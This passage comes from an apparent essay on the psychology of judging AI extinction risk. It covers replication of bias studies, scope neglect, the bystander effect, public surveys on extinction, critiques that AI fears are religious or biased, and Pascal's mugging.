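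Many published findings in psychology fail when repeated, which is another reason for caution. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported attempts to repeat 100 published studies. A statistically significant effect had appeared in 97% of the originals, but it appeared in only 36% of the repetitions. Studies of thinking and memory were repeated successfully about half the time, and those in social psychology about a quarter of the time. Tversky and Kahneman's findings have generally done better. Klein and colleagues successfully repeated anchoring, and also the finding that people choose differently between the same options when the wording stresses lives lost instead of lives saved. In Yudkowsky's chapter, the findings on anchoring, hindsight bias and the narrow limits are reliable, but the newspaper correlations are doubtful.

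Gigerenzer's criticism is also less reassuring about extinction than about everyday reasoning. People reason better when they can count cases, when the questions are chosen fairly, and when they soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters have all three advantages, and when they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Someone estimating the chance that AI will end humanity has none of them. There are no past cases to count, and if the event happened, nobody would be left to check the forecast.

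## Why do people who accept the risk care or act so little?

A person can estimate the chance of a catastrophe sensibly and still do nothing about it. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) suggested that this happens because people judge a technology by their general feeling about it, respond only weakly to the size of a loss, and wait to see what others do. He also suspected, though nobody had tested it, that the thought of human extinction puts people in a different frame of mind.

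### Useful technologies seem safe

People often judge both how risky and how useful something is from one overall feeling that it is good or bad. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic. Finucane (2000) tested it in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* by giving people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who learned that it was riskier also judged it less useful, and people who learned that it was more useful also judged it safer, though the information gave them no reason to. In a separate experiment, the link between high benefit and low risk grew stronger when people had to answer quickly.

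In reality, greater risk often comes with greater benefit. People soon abandon a technology that is both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous ones still in use tend to be useful. Financial analysts expect higher returns from riskier stocks when they are familiar with the stocks. But in a 2000 study by Yoav Ganzach, analysts judging unfamiliar stocks expected the "good" ones to have high returns and low risk. People seem to rely on a general feeling when they know little about something, and no one knows much about a technology that does not exist yet.

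Yudkowsky used himself as an example. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected greater benefits from nanotechnology than from biotechnology, but worried more about an engineered virus than about the misuse of nanotechnology. He expected the most from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After working through the problems in detail, he ranked the benefits much as before but reversed his ranking of the dangers, because a more powerful technology can also do more harm. This account relies on his memory of his own thinking, but it fits the messages he wrote in the 1990s.

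The experiment has held up fairly well. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated it with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits, and then rated them again. Three of the four predicted effects appeared, but texts that played down the benefits, for instance by explaining that natural gas cannot run a refrigerator motor, did not make the technologies seem riskier.

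Praise for a technology still made it seem safer, which is the effect that matters most for Yudkowsky's story. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings are the cause. Some participants may have taken "beneficial" to mean good on balance, in which case news of a danger should lower how beneficial they rated the technology. That reading does not explain why news of a benefit should lower the perceived risk.

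Many people do keep the two judgments separate. In a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), the second-largest group of respondents expected medical advances from AI along with mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

General feelings also affect how people respond to numbers. Paul Slovic and colleagues asked separate groups to rate, from 0 to 20, their support for an airport buying new safety equipment. Average support was 10.4 when the equipment would save 150 lives and 13.6 when it would save "98% of 150 lives", which is 147. Even saving 85% of 150 lives drew more support than saving all 150. The usual explanation is that few people know whether 150 lives is a lot for an airport to save, but everyone can see that 98% is close to the maximum.

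Scope neglect is the failure to respond to the size of a problem. In the best-known experiment on it, William Desvousges and colleagues told three groups of people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much extra they would pay for nets to save the birds. The stated number of birds was different for each group.

| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Offer per bird |
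|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

When researchers asked people in four western American states about preserving local wilderness, the offers for a single area were nearly as high as those for all 57, which were only 28% larger. People are similarly insensitive to the number of human lives at stake. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, people offered $3.78 to remove a small risk of death and $15.23 to remove one about 600 times as large. If the amount offered rises with the logarithm of the risk, those two figures imply about $4 more for each tenfold increase. Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene found that saving ten times as many lives made no difference to what people would pay.

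Psychologists disagree about why. Kahneman and colleagues thought that people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and decide how much to pay by how the image makes them feel. Another theory is that people pay for the satisfaction of having done something good, and that $80 buys enough of it however many birds are saved. A third is that people have a rough sum in mind for "the environment" and give it in answer to any question on the subject.

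All three theories explain the bird results, but they suggest different reasons why people neglect extinction. If people decide how much to give based on a mental image, extinction gets less because it has no single victim to picture. If people give to feel satisfied, they can get that feeling from an easier cause. Yudkowsky listed this among the possible reasons why so few people worked on existential risks. If people set aside a fixed sum for each kind of cause, extinction may get nothing because most people have no category for it.

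Economists have disagreed about these surveys for decades because courts and governments use them to put a price on damage to nature. The bird study came out of research that Exxon funded after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and the company stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. In 1993 a government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised that a survey should be considered unreliable if its answers did not vary adequately with the scale of the damage. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued in 1994 that such surveys were unreliable, because answers that barely change with the amount of damage cannot measure what the damage is worth to people. On their view, the answers are weak evidence of how much anyone values birds, or human lives.

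Defenders of the method blamed the questionnaire. Michael Hanemann pointed out that it had also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who thought in percentages would have seen three small problems of nearly the same size. Richard Carson reviewed the tests in 1997 and reported that in most of them people did offer more money for larger benefits. Nobody should expect offers to rise in strict proportion, since a person who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds may not have $8,000 to save 200,000.

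This criticism weakens the bird study considerably, but a statistically detectable response can still be tiny. Participants in the drinking water study passed the test by offering more money when the risk was larger, but they offered about 150 times less per unit of risk than they did when it was small.

A related finding has replicated less well. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people thought saving a fixed number of lives was more worthwhile when fewer people were in danger overall. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the original studies with 4,799 people in five samples, using choices such as saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or 4,500 out of 250,000. Both replications of one study confirmed the preference for saving the larger proportion, but all three replications of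 the other found the opposite, so the effect probably depends on how the experimenter asks the question.

If people do think in proportions, work on existential risk will tend to sound disappointing. Cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, but "one percentage point" sounds much less impressive than "98% of 150 lives".

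### Smoke in the room

Bibb Latané and John Darley ran experiments in the late 1960s to find out why people fail to act in emergencies. In one, smoke entered a room where students were waiting. Of the students waiting alone, 75% reported it. When three students waited together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. If each of the three had been as likely to act as a student alone, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). A student who sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who deliberately ignored the smoke, reported it only 10% of the time, even when the room became hazy.

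In another experiment, a student who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure received help 85% of the time when there was one bystander but only 31% when there were five. Psychologists explain this bystander effect in two ways. Each person in a group feels less responsible because someone else could help. People are also unsure whether they are seeing an emergency, so they look to the others, who are just as unsure and trying to appear calm. The second explanation fits the smoke experiment better, since the smoke endangered the participants themselves and even selfish people would have acted.

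People sometimes asked Yudkowsky why, if some existential risk was real, so few were doing anything about it. He replied that the questioners might be behaving like the students in the bystander experiments, glancing around to see whether anyone else looked worried. He had a point, because the calm of people who are only watching one another is almost no evidence of safety. But if others have examined the danger themselves and found nothing, their calm is a reason to relax.

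Later research has made the bystander effect look weaker, especially outside the laboratory. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the results of experiments with more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when other bystanders were present, but that the effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies. In a study published in 2020, Richard Philpot and colleagues watched security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and a victim was more likely to get help when more people were present.

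The street footage contradicts the popular conclusion that a crowd leaves victims without help, but it does not refute the theory that individuals hold back in a crowd. If each of ten bystanders has a 20% chance of stepping in, and they decide independently, at least one will step in 89% of the time.

The danger from AI resembles the smoke more than the street fights. Anyone can see a fight, but experts disagree publicly about whether AI could end humanity. A bystander can also break up a fight in seconds, while hardly anyone can stop a company from training a model. Someone who accepts the risk and does nothing may have correctly concluded that acting alone would change very little. Victims are usually advised to ask one particular person in the crowd for help, but with an existential risk there is no obvious person to ask.

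The LessWrong post *Large scale problems, cognitive biases, and existential risk* discusses a study that suggests another explanation. The larger and more complex a problem looked, the more people avoided learning about it and the more they trusted the government to handle it. The post suggested talking about large asteroids first, because they are easier to understand.

### Does extinction put people in a different frame of mind?

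The 1918 influenza killed 25 to 50 million people, and the Second World War about 60 million. Yudkowsky believed that people think differently about much larger disasters, such as 500 million deaths or human extinction, as if these belonged to a "separate magisterium" with its own rules. He had heard people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity did not deserve to survive. The same people would be outraged by a proposal to destroy Paris, although the end of humanity would include Paris. He thought they were reacting to the phrase "end of the world", which they knew from myths and films, rather than to the event itself.

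He called this an anecdotal observation and thought that psychologists should study the subject by experiment.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) was the first study of how ordinary people judge the badness of human extinction. Of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and most felt strongly that people should prevent it. The researchers then used a thought experiment from Derek Parfit, in which participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those participants which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% to 100%.

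Parfit thought the second step was much worse, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its population but not from extinction. Most participants disagreed. Other groups answered altered versions of the question, and the table shows the share who thought the second step was worse.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
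| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but survivors would go on to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people concentrate on the victims and tend to forget the future. Participants found it easier to see something special in the loss of a species when the victims were zebras. A reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share who considered extinction uniquely bad, though a reminder in bold type may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. (The figure for sterility in the American sample could be due to chance.)

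The low figures in the first row are not by themselves evidence of a mistake. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so anyone who counts only the living, and not the future people in Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, should consider the first step worse. But the answers to the altered questions suggest that some participants cared about the future once they thought of it.

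People who work against extinction judge it very differently. Of 28 who named existential risk as their most important cause and ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 24 considered the final step worse without prompting. The researchers recruited them largely through the effective altruism movement, where such arguments are familiar, so the study cannot show whether this view led them to the work or came from it.

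On the whole, these results count against Yudkowsky. He thought that deaths stop seeming bad when a disaster is large enough, but most participants cared so much about the deaths that they overlooked everything else. He was right about a minority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 7% of Americans and 9% of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be good, and that another fifth to a quarter thought it neither good nor bad. The experiments also don't test part of his claim, because he placed the change at around 500 million deaths, and a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity is already far beyond that. A proper test would compare extinction with a disaster on the scale of the world wars.

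### A priority, but not the first

Surveys by Coleman and colleagues show how little people can act on a risk they accept. The surveys covered extinction from any cause, with AI as one example among several. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. Of the Americans, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk. The Americans believed the world should spend 11% of its income on doing so, and guessed that it spent 2%.

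When asked about the risk on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another sample ranked it against seven other goals, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead only of transport and car crashes. People who agree with an urgent statement in a survey may therefore be less committed to acting on it than their answers suggest.

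Participants also said how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved top priority, with a median answer of 30% in the United States and 40% in China. The researchers tried to change this with two experiments.

In the first, half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority, then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The comparison was meant to make the difference in scale obvious. The median chance they required for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% among people who had not considered the city. But when they chose between spending on extinction and on other problems, their answers were almost the same as the other group's.

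In the second experiment, people received ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value, the likelihood of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. In one exercise, an unlikely volcanic eruption justified costly precautions because it would kill thousands. Most participants learned the method, but their priorities did not change. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group, so the training seems to have made the risk look smaller.

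This suggests that explaining the arithmetic may do little to overcome scope neglect. The city exercise corrected people's stated standard, but that standard apparently had little to do with what they wanted society to fund.

Still, their priorities are not obviously irrational. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people over a century is an expected 400 million deaths, or about four million a year. That is more than three times the number who die on the world's roads, and participants ranked the two in the same order. But roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, and better health care or less poverty could have delayed many of those deaths. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now could reasonably put health care and poverty first. Whether extinction should outrank them depends, again, on how much future generations count.

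The same surveys offer some support for the idea that people leave the problem to others. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated governments' power to reduce the risk at 5.8 and ordinary citizens' at 3.0. They may well be right, but this belief gives an individual little reason to act.

### Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

By 2023, concern about AI had spread well beyond the old mailing lists. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Among AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among the audience at a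 Harvard event before it began. Attendees chose to come, and the question was worded slightly differently, so this figure reflects an already worried audience rather than the public.

Some critics think worrying about existential risk from AI does harm. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If people's concern is limited, worrying about a dramatic danger could leave less for biased hiring software or fake pornography.

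Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British. One group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, participants also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

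The headlines about doom made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, and people in it considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

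In the first experiment, the headlines about doom even made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. The affect heuristic would predict this, since bad news of one kind should make people feel worse about AI in general. The evidence for this effect was much weaker in the third experiment.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by examining each premise of the critics' argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It found the argument largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had not fallen as talk of extinction grew, and in some cases had risen.

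These findings are more consistent with the surveys of priorities than they may seem. People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, and they have to choose between the two only when they must rank them or divide a budget between them. When Coleman and colleagues made participants choose, they mostly favored present problems.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with headlines measured what individuals felt a few minutes later, so it leaves open whether talk of extinction changes what institutions fund, study and regulate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that governments, foundations and newsrooms have limited staff and money and may well have to choose what to work on. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI already make documented social and environmental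 harms harder to see.

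## Were those who feared AI biased too?

Some critics went further than calling talk of extinction a distraction and attributed the fear itself to bias. They explained it as religious longing, a small group's inflated opinion of its own reasoning, or a tendency to be swayed by enormous numbers. Yudkowsky could hardly object to psychological explanations in general, since he had published a long list of ways in which judgment fails. But he had also warned that learning such a list can make people reason worse.

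### Can knowing about bias make people reason worse?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that agrees with what one already thinks. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three, and he told them whether each fitted, until they felt sure enough to announce the rule. A student who suspected "numbers increasing by two" would typically try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear that both fitted, and announce that rule. The numbers only had to ascend, which trying 1-2-50 would have suggested. Six students, or 21%, got the rule right at their first announcement. According to Yudkowsky, repetitions of the experiment usually report a success rate of around 20%.

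Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that trying examples one expects to fit works well when the guess is too broad. If the rule had been "increasing by two" and a student had guessed "any ascending numbers", trying 1-5-20 would have exposed the error. Wason's task is hard because his rule was much broader than anything 2-4-6 suggests. His students also had no reason to care which rule was right, while people arguing about the end of the world usually care a great deal about the answer.

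When people care about an issue, they tend to examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, which psychologists call disconfirmation bias. They ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a claim they like, but whether it compels them to believe one they don't. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge tested this in 2000 with arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Students rated the arguments for their own side more highly, even when the researchers encouraged them to be objective, and spent more time looking for flaws in the rest. When students could choose which arguments to read, they chose those for their own side. After reading an apparently balanced set of arguments, the students held views that were further apart than before. These effects were stronger in students with strong opinions and in those who knew most about politics,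 presumably because they could think of more counterarguments.

Later research supports only part of this. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter gave more than 10,000 people factual corrections on 52 political issues and found none that reliably pushed people further from the facts. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence about gun control and other disputed policies, and on average they moved towards the evidence whichever side they had started on. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand examined the related claim that people who reason well are more partisan. In three studies, people judged evidence partly by their political side, but better reasoners did so no more than others once the researchers accounted for what people already believed about the facts. People therefore do seem to favour their own side, but it is doubtful that evidence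 usually drives informed people apart.

Yudkowsky's warning does not depend on the doubtful part. Suppose each side of a dispute has ten arguments, five of them flawed, and a reader looks for flaws only in the other side's. If she finds one in five of the flaws, she is left with ten arguments against nine. If she then studies biases and learns to find four in five, she is left with ten against six and feels much surer, though an even-handed reader with the same skill would have six on each side. Yudkowsky anticipated that such a reader might cleverly dismiss Taber and Lodge's study as confirmation bias, because they had predicted six effects and found all six. If so, he wrote, he had harmed the reader by teaching them one more bias to accuse people of.

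People may also make up their minds before they realise it. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between two job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average they gave the likelier offer a probability of 66%, but 23 of the 24 took it. The group was small, and choosing a job is different from judging whether AI is dangerous. Still, someone who says they are two-thirds convinced that AI is harmless, or that it is deadly, may have less doubt than they report.

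### Refuting the claim before diagnosing the person

At the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky warned that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will look like at least one known psychological error. A detailed warning about AI looks like the conjunction fallacy, a dramatic one looks like Bostrom's good-story bias, and a confident one looks like overconfidence. Reassurances can look like biases just as easily. Since nearly any claim about the future will resemble some known bias, the resemblance is weak evidence that the claim is false.

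His rule was to refute a person's factual errors before accusing them of psychological ones. If there are no factual errors, the psychology hardly matters. He gave the example of a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A critic might, perhaps rightly, call the book extreme or a symptom of the author's inability to cope with complex modern society, but would still have to study astronomy to find out how often asteroids hit the Earth. He complained that the journalist Joel Garreau seemed to treat a slow takeoff as more mature and sophisticated than a fast one, when the speed of a takeoff is a technical question.

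He thought the heuristics and biases programme was harder to abuse than psychoanalysis. To accuse someone of the conjunction fallacy, a critic has to list the details that make the story improbable, which brings the argument back to the facts.

The rule is sound for arguments that a reader can check, but few people can check everything. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he borrowed the term "trusted system" from computer security, where it means a system that can do damage if it is unreliable. Readers who accept an expert's estimate of a risk trust that the expert did not check equations a little harder when the results were unwelcome, so the expert's psychology is part of the evidence. Yudkowsky himself came close to breaking the rule. When people asked him why so few worked on a risk, he told them that they might be behaving like bystanders in a smoky room.

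### A religion in disguise?

James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, made one of the earliest charges of this kind in an essay on the politics of transhumanism. He described the singularity as a "techno-Rapture" for secular, alienated and rather powerless enthusiasts. In his view, it appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action. Yudkowsky replied on the Extropians list on 6 January 2002 that Hughes's source for the religious connection mentioned the singularity only in passing and gave no evidence. He argued that people who believed in the singularity had given technical reasons, and that Hughes had to show these were inadequate before attributing the belief to religious fervour. He added that thousands of years of human stories about flying had not stopped the Wright brothers from leaving the ground. He also offered SIAI's work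 as an example of collective action.

Hughes developed the charge in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), which also contains Yudkowsky's two chapters. He defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one. He found it in medieval peasant revolts, Chinese Buddhist uprisings and revolutionary socialism, and saw the same pattern in predictions of the singularity. For example, Moravec had written that humans who stayed too long on "slow Earth" might routinely be eaten by faster-changing neighbours. Hughes thought this sounded like damnation for late adopters of new technology.

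He listed four biases that tend to come with this way of thinking:

- Utopian: excessive confidence that things will turn out wonderfully.
- Apocalyptic: excessive confidence that they will turn out terribly.
- Fatalist: the belief that nothing people do can change the outcome.
- Messianic: the belief that one person, group or project has a unique part in saving the world.

The new version was much more careful than the old. Hughes wrote that he was not judging the evidence for any particular danger, and that great alarm can be justified, as it was during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He also thought apocalyptic anxiety could be useful. In the late 1990s many programs stored years as two digits, and people feared that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail. Partly because of exaggerated fears, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January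 2000 passed quietly. Many analysts think the repairs averted real failures, but others still dispute how much of the spending was necessary, and the quiet day doesn't settle the dispute because both sides would expect it.

Hughes's best point was that all four biases lead people to underestimate what ordinary collective action can achieve. He argued that even messianists want the public's approval rather than its support for a policy. This fits SIAI in its early years, when Yudkowsky dismissed regulation and expected a small team of careful programmers to save everyone, but it fits his call for an international treaty in 2026 far less well. The argument also concerns how to respond to a danger, not whether the danger exists, so a person with messianic ideas about their own project could still be right that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

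Hughes feared violence as well. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* he warned that people who divide the world into friends and enemies of salvation may come to see murder as justified, and that a movement that blames particular scientists or firms is more dangerous than one that wants rules for a whole field. In a later article in the journal *Zygon*, he added that religious and secular opponents of transhumanism had begun to include it in their own visions of the end of the world, so that all sides now believed humanity's fate was at stake. He thought his own side could deceive itself too. In *Belief in Progress vs. Rational Uncertainty* (Hughes, 2010), he described transhumanists as torn between faith in inevitable progress and awareness that humanity might destroy itself.

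The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related complaint about fatalism in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century also agreed that the future looked so grim that they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes this passage and calls his phrase "drumbeat of doom" misleading. The survey does not show that warnings caused the resignation, since gloomy people may be the ones who believe gloomy forecasts. If warnings did cause it, that would be a reason to word them more carefully, but the forecasts could still be correct.

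### Carrico and the "superlative"

The rhetorician Dale Carrico took the religious comparison furthest. In *A Superlative Schema* (2007), he argued that futurists had given technical names to three attributes of God. Omniscience became superintelligence, omnipotence became vastly extended powers and lifespans, and perfect goodness became superabundance, an economy without scarcity. Theologians had never reconciled the original attributes, he wrote, because a God who can do anything seems unable to know everything in advance. He thought this futurism came from a deep fear of human limits and distracted from democratic arguments about real technologies.

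The comparison fails because a superintelligence could be dangerous without being omniscient, just as people drove other species to extinction without knowing everything. Carrico might have answered that this misses his purpose, since he wrote that his critique was "not finally a critique about technology". He attributed most of the objections he had received to people who were either not serious or reactionary. This makes his theory very hard to test, because disagreement with it counts as further evidence for it.

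The best reply came from an anonymous commenter who signed as "Utilitarian" under another of Carrico's posts, *The Superlative Summary* (2007). Utilitarian agreed that words such as "immortality" promised things nobody would ever achieve, and that some enthusiasts, including Goertzel, had been making badly calibrated claims for years. But Utilitarian argued that the comparison with religion proved little. People take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar motives, but only antibiotics cure infections, so a critic eventually has to examine the substance of the claims.

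Another commenter, jimf, thought an impartial examination was impossible inside a cult. He described a member of the SL4 mailing list who had reproached himself, apparently in earnest, for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI. Nobody on the list had seemed to find this outrageous, according to jimf, who put the probability of such an accident at "a fat zero". Utilitarian agreed that it was close to zero but denied that there was a cult, because the best-known figures criticised one another's ideas and none of them led the rest. If jimf's account is accurate, the list's reaction still counts against its members' judgment, since they should have found alarm about a hobbyist's Christmas project absurd. But that error concerns how close the danger was, and they could still have been right about how AI might cause a catastrophe.

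### Does it matter where the idea came from?

Later critics look to history instead of psychology. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, they traced the ambition to build AGI through these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. It appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that has a stake in the question because of its close ties to effective altruism.

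Torres and Gebru are right that the history is continuous, and knowing it can help readers spot inherited assumptions. One is the ambition to become posthuman, which Bostrom built into his definition of existential risk.

The history is much less informative about the probability of extinction. People with the same background disagree completely about what to do. In January 2026, More opposed a ban on superintelligence, while Yudkowsky demanded one. People with other backgrounds have had the same fear. Turing and Good wrote about machines taking control decades before there were any Extropians. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed the methods behind today's AI, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If the fear were simply a product of transhumanism, it should be rare among people who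 never held transhumanist views.

### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

Goertzel was one of SIAI's advisers and enjoyed its conferences. In October 2010, after SIAI supporters criticised a post about his own AI project, he responded with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Hughes directed, also published it. In IEET's copy, the "scary idea" is that anyone who succeeded in building advanced AGI, including Goertzel, would very probably end the human race by accident.

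Goertzel complained that nobody had written the argument down clearly, so he had to construct it himself. In his version, if someone builds an AGI without a provably Friendly design, it will probably go through a hard takeoff, and the resulting mind will probably be one of the vast majority whose values have no place for humans. He granted that the conclusion followed from the premises but did not accept the premises. He also asked what "provably" could mean, because a mathematical proof applies to the real world only if certain assumptions about the world are true, and somebody has to judge whether they are. He agreed that advanced AGI would carry significant risks.

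Readers on LessWrong wondered why Goertzel expected his own design to produce a good intelligence explosion, since he seemed to accept that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value. Another reader thought Goertzel had misunderstood the difficulty with human values. Goertzel had described it as the danger that a machine's roughly human values would drift, but the reader thought the harder problem was giving a machine such values at all.

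Each side could have accused the other of bias. Goertzel was trying to build what SIAI called deadly, so he had a strong motive to think it safe. SIAI depended on donations from people who were worried, so it had a motive to think AI dangerous. Neither motive shows who was right. Goertzel's request for a written argument was more useful than such accusations, because anyone could see whether SIAI met it.

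### Karnofsky on the institute's record

Karnofsky assessed SIAI as a charity. He wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think a donation to SIAI would do much good, and two years later he explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Besides his argument about tool AI, he objected that SIAI had few impressive outside endorsements, had done little that outsiders could check, and believed without much evidence that its people were unusually rational. He also thought its work might increase the danger.

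Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, had already quoted one endorsement in Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), a record of their discussions. It came from Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit he was right. Tallinn also admitted that nobody knew how long it would be before anyone needed the safety tools he hoped SIAI would develop, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

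SIAI conceded much of the criticism. Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and said that some of Karnofsky's complaints were correct, especially those about the organisation's past competence, and that the rest were wrong but SIAI had not yet answered them clearly in writing. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute was making comprehensive changes. Karnofsky counted the admission in SIAI's favour.

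These objections to the people running a research programme matter to donors who cannot check the research themselves. Such donors have to judge the people instead, and their record, their critics and their willingness to accept correction are all relevant evidence. The same facts are only weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, so a badly run programme is a reason to fund a different one rather than to dismiss the risk.

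### Pascal's mugging

Some of SIAI's supporters thought its record hardly mattered. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of those he met argued mainly that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. His 2012 post noted that SIAI's own representatives rejected this reasoning and wanted support only if their arguments were strong and the organisation worked well. The supporters' reasoning has a well-known flaw, which Yudkowsky himself named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007.

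Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. A sensible person thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But suppose she puts the probability that the threat is real at one in 10^20, and the stranger threatens 10^30 people. The expected number of deaths is 10^30 × 10^−20, or ten billion, which is more than everyone alive, so by this calculation she should pay. If she lowers her estimate to one in 10^40, he can raise the threat to 10^50 people, and the expected number of deaths is again ten billion.

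The mugger can easily add zeros, and there are much faster ways to write large numbers. In one notation mathematicians use, 3↑3 means 3 to the power of 3, or 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers made of about 7.6 trillion threes. Yudkowsky's mugger used four arrows. No ordinary method of estimating probabilities gives any small enough to cancel a number that large.

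Hanson suggested a way out. If one person's choice decides the fate of *N* others, only about one person in *N* can be in that position, so the probability of being that person should shrink at least as fast as *N* grows. A threat against 10^30 people then gets a probability of at most about one in 10^30 and is worth at most about one expected death, before the listener considers how unlikely magic powers are. This penalty also weakens Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste. His lower estimate is 10^23 lives a century, and a one in 10^20 chance of securing them would be worth a thousand lives if there were no penalty. Once the penalty applies, people need strong evidence that they are among the few who can decide the future of a supercluster.

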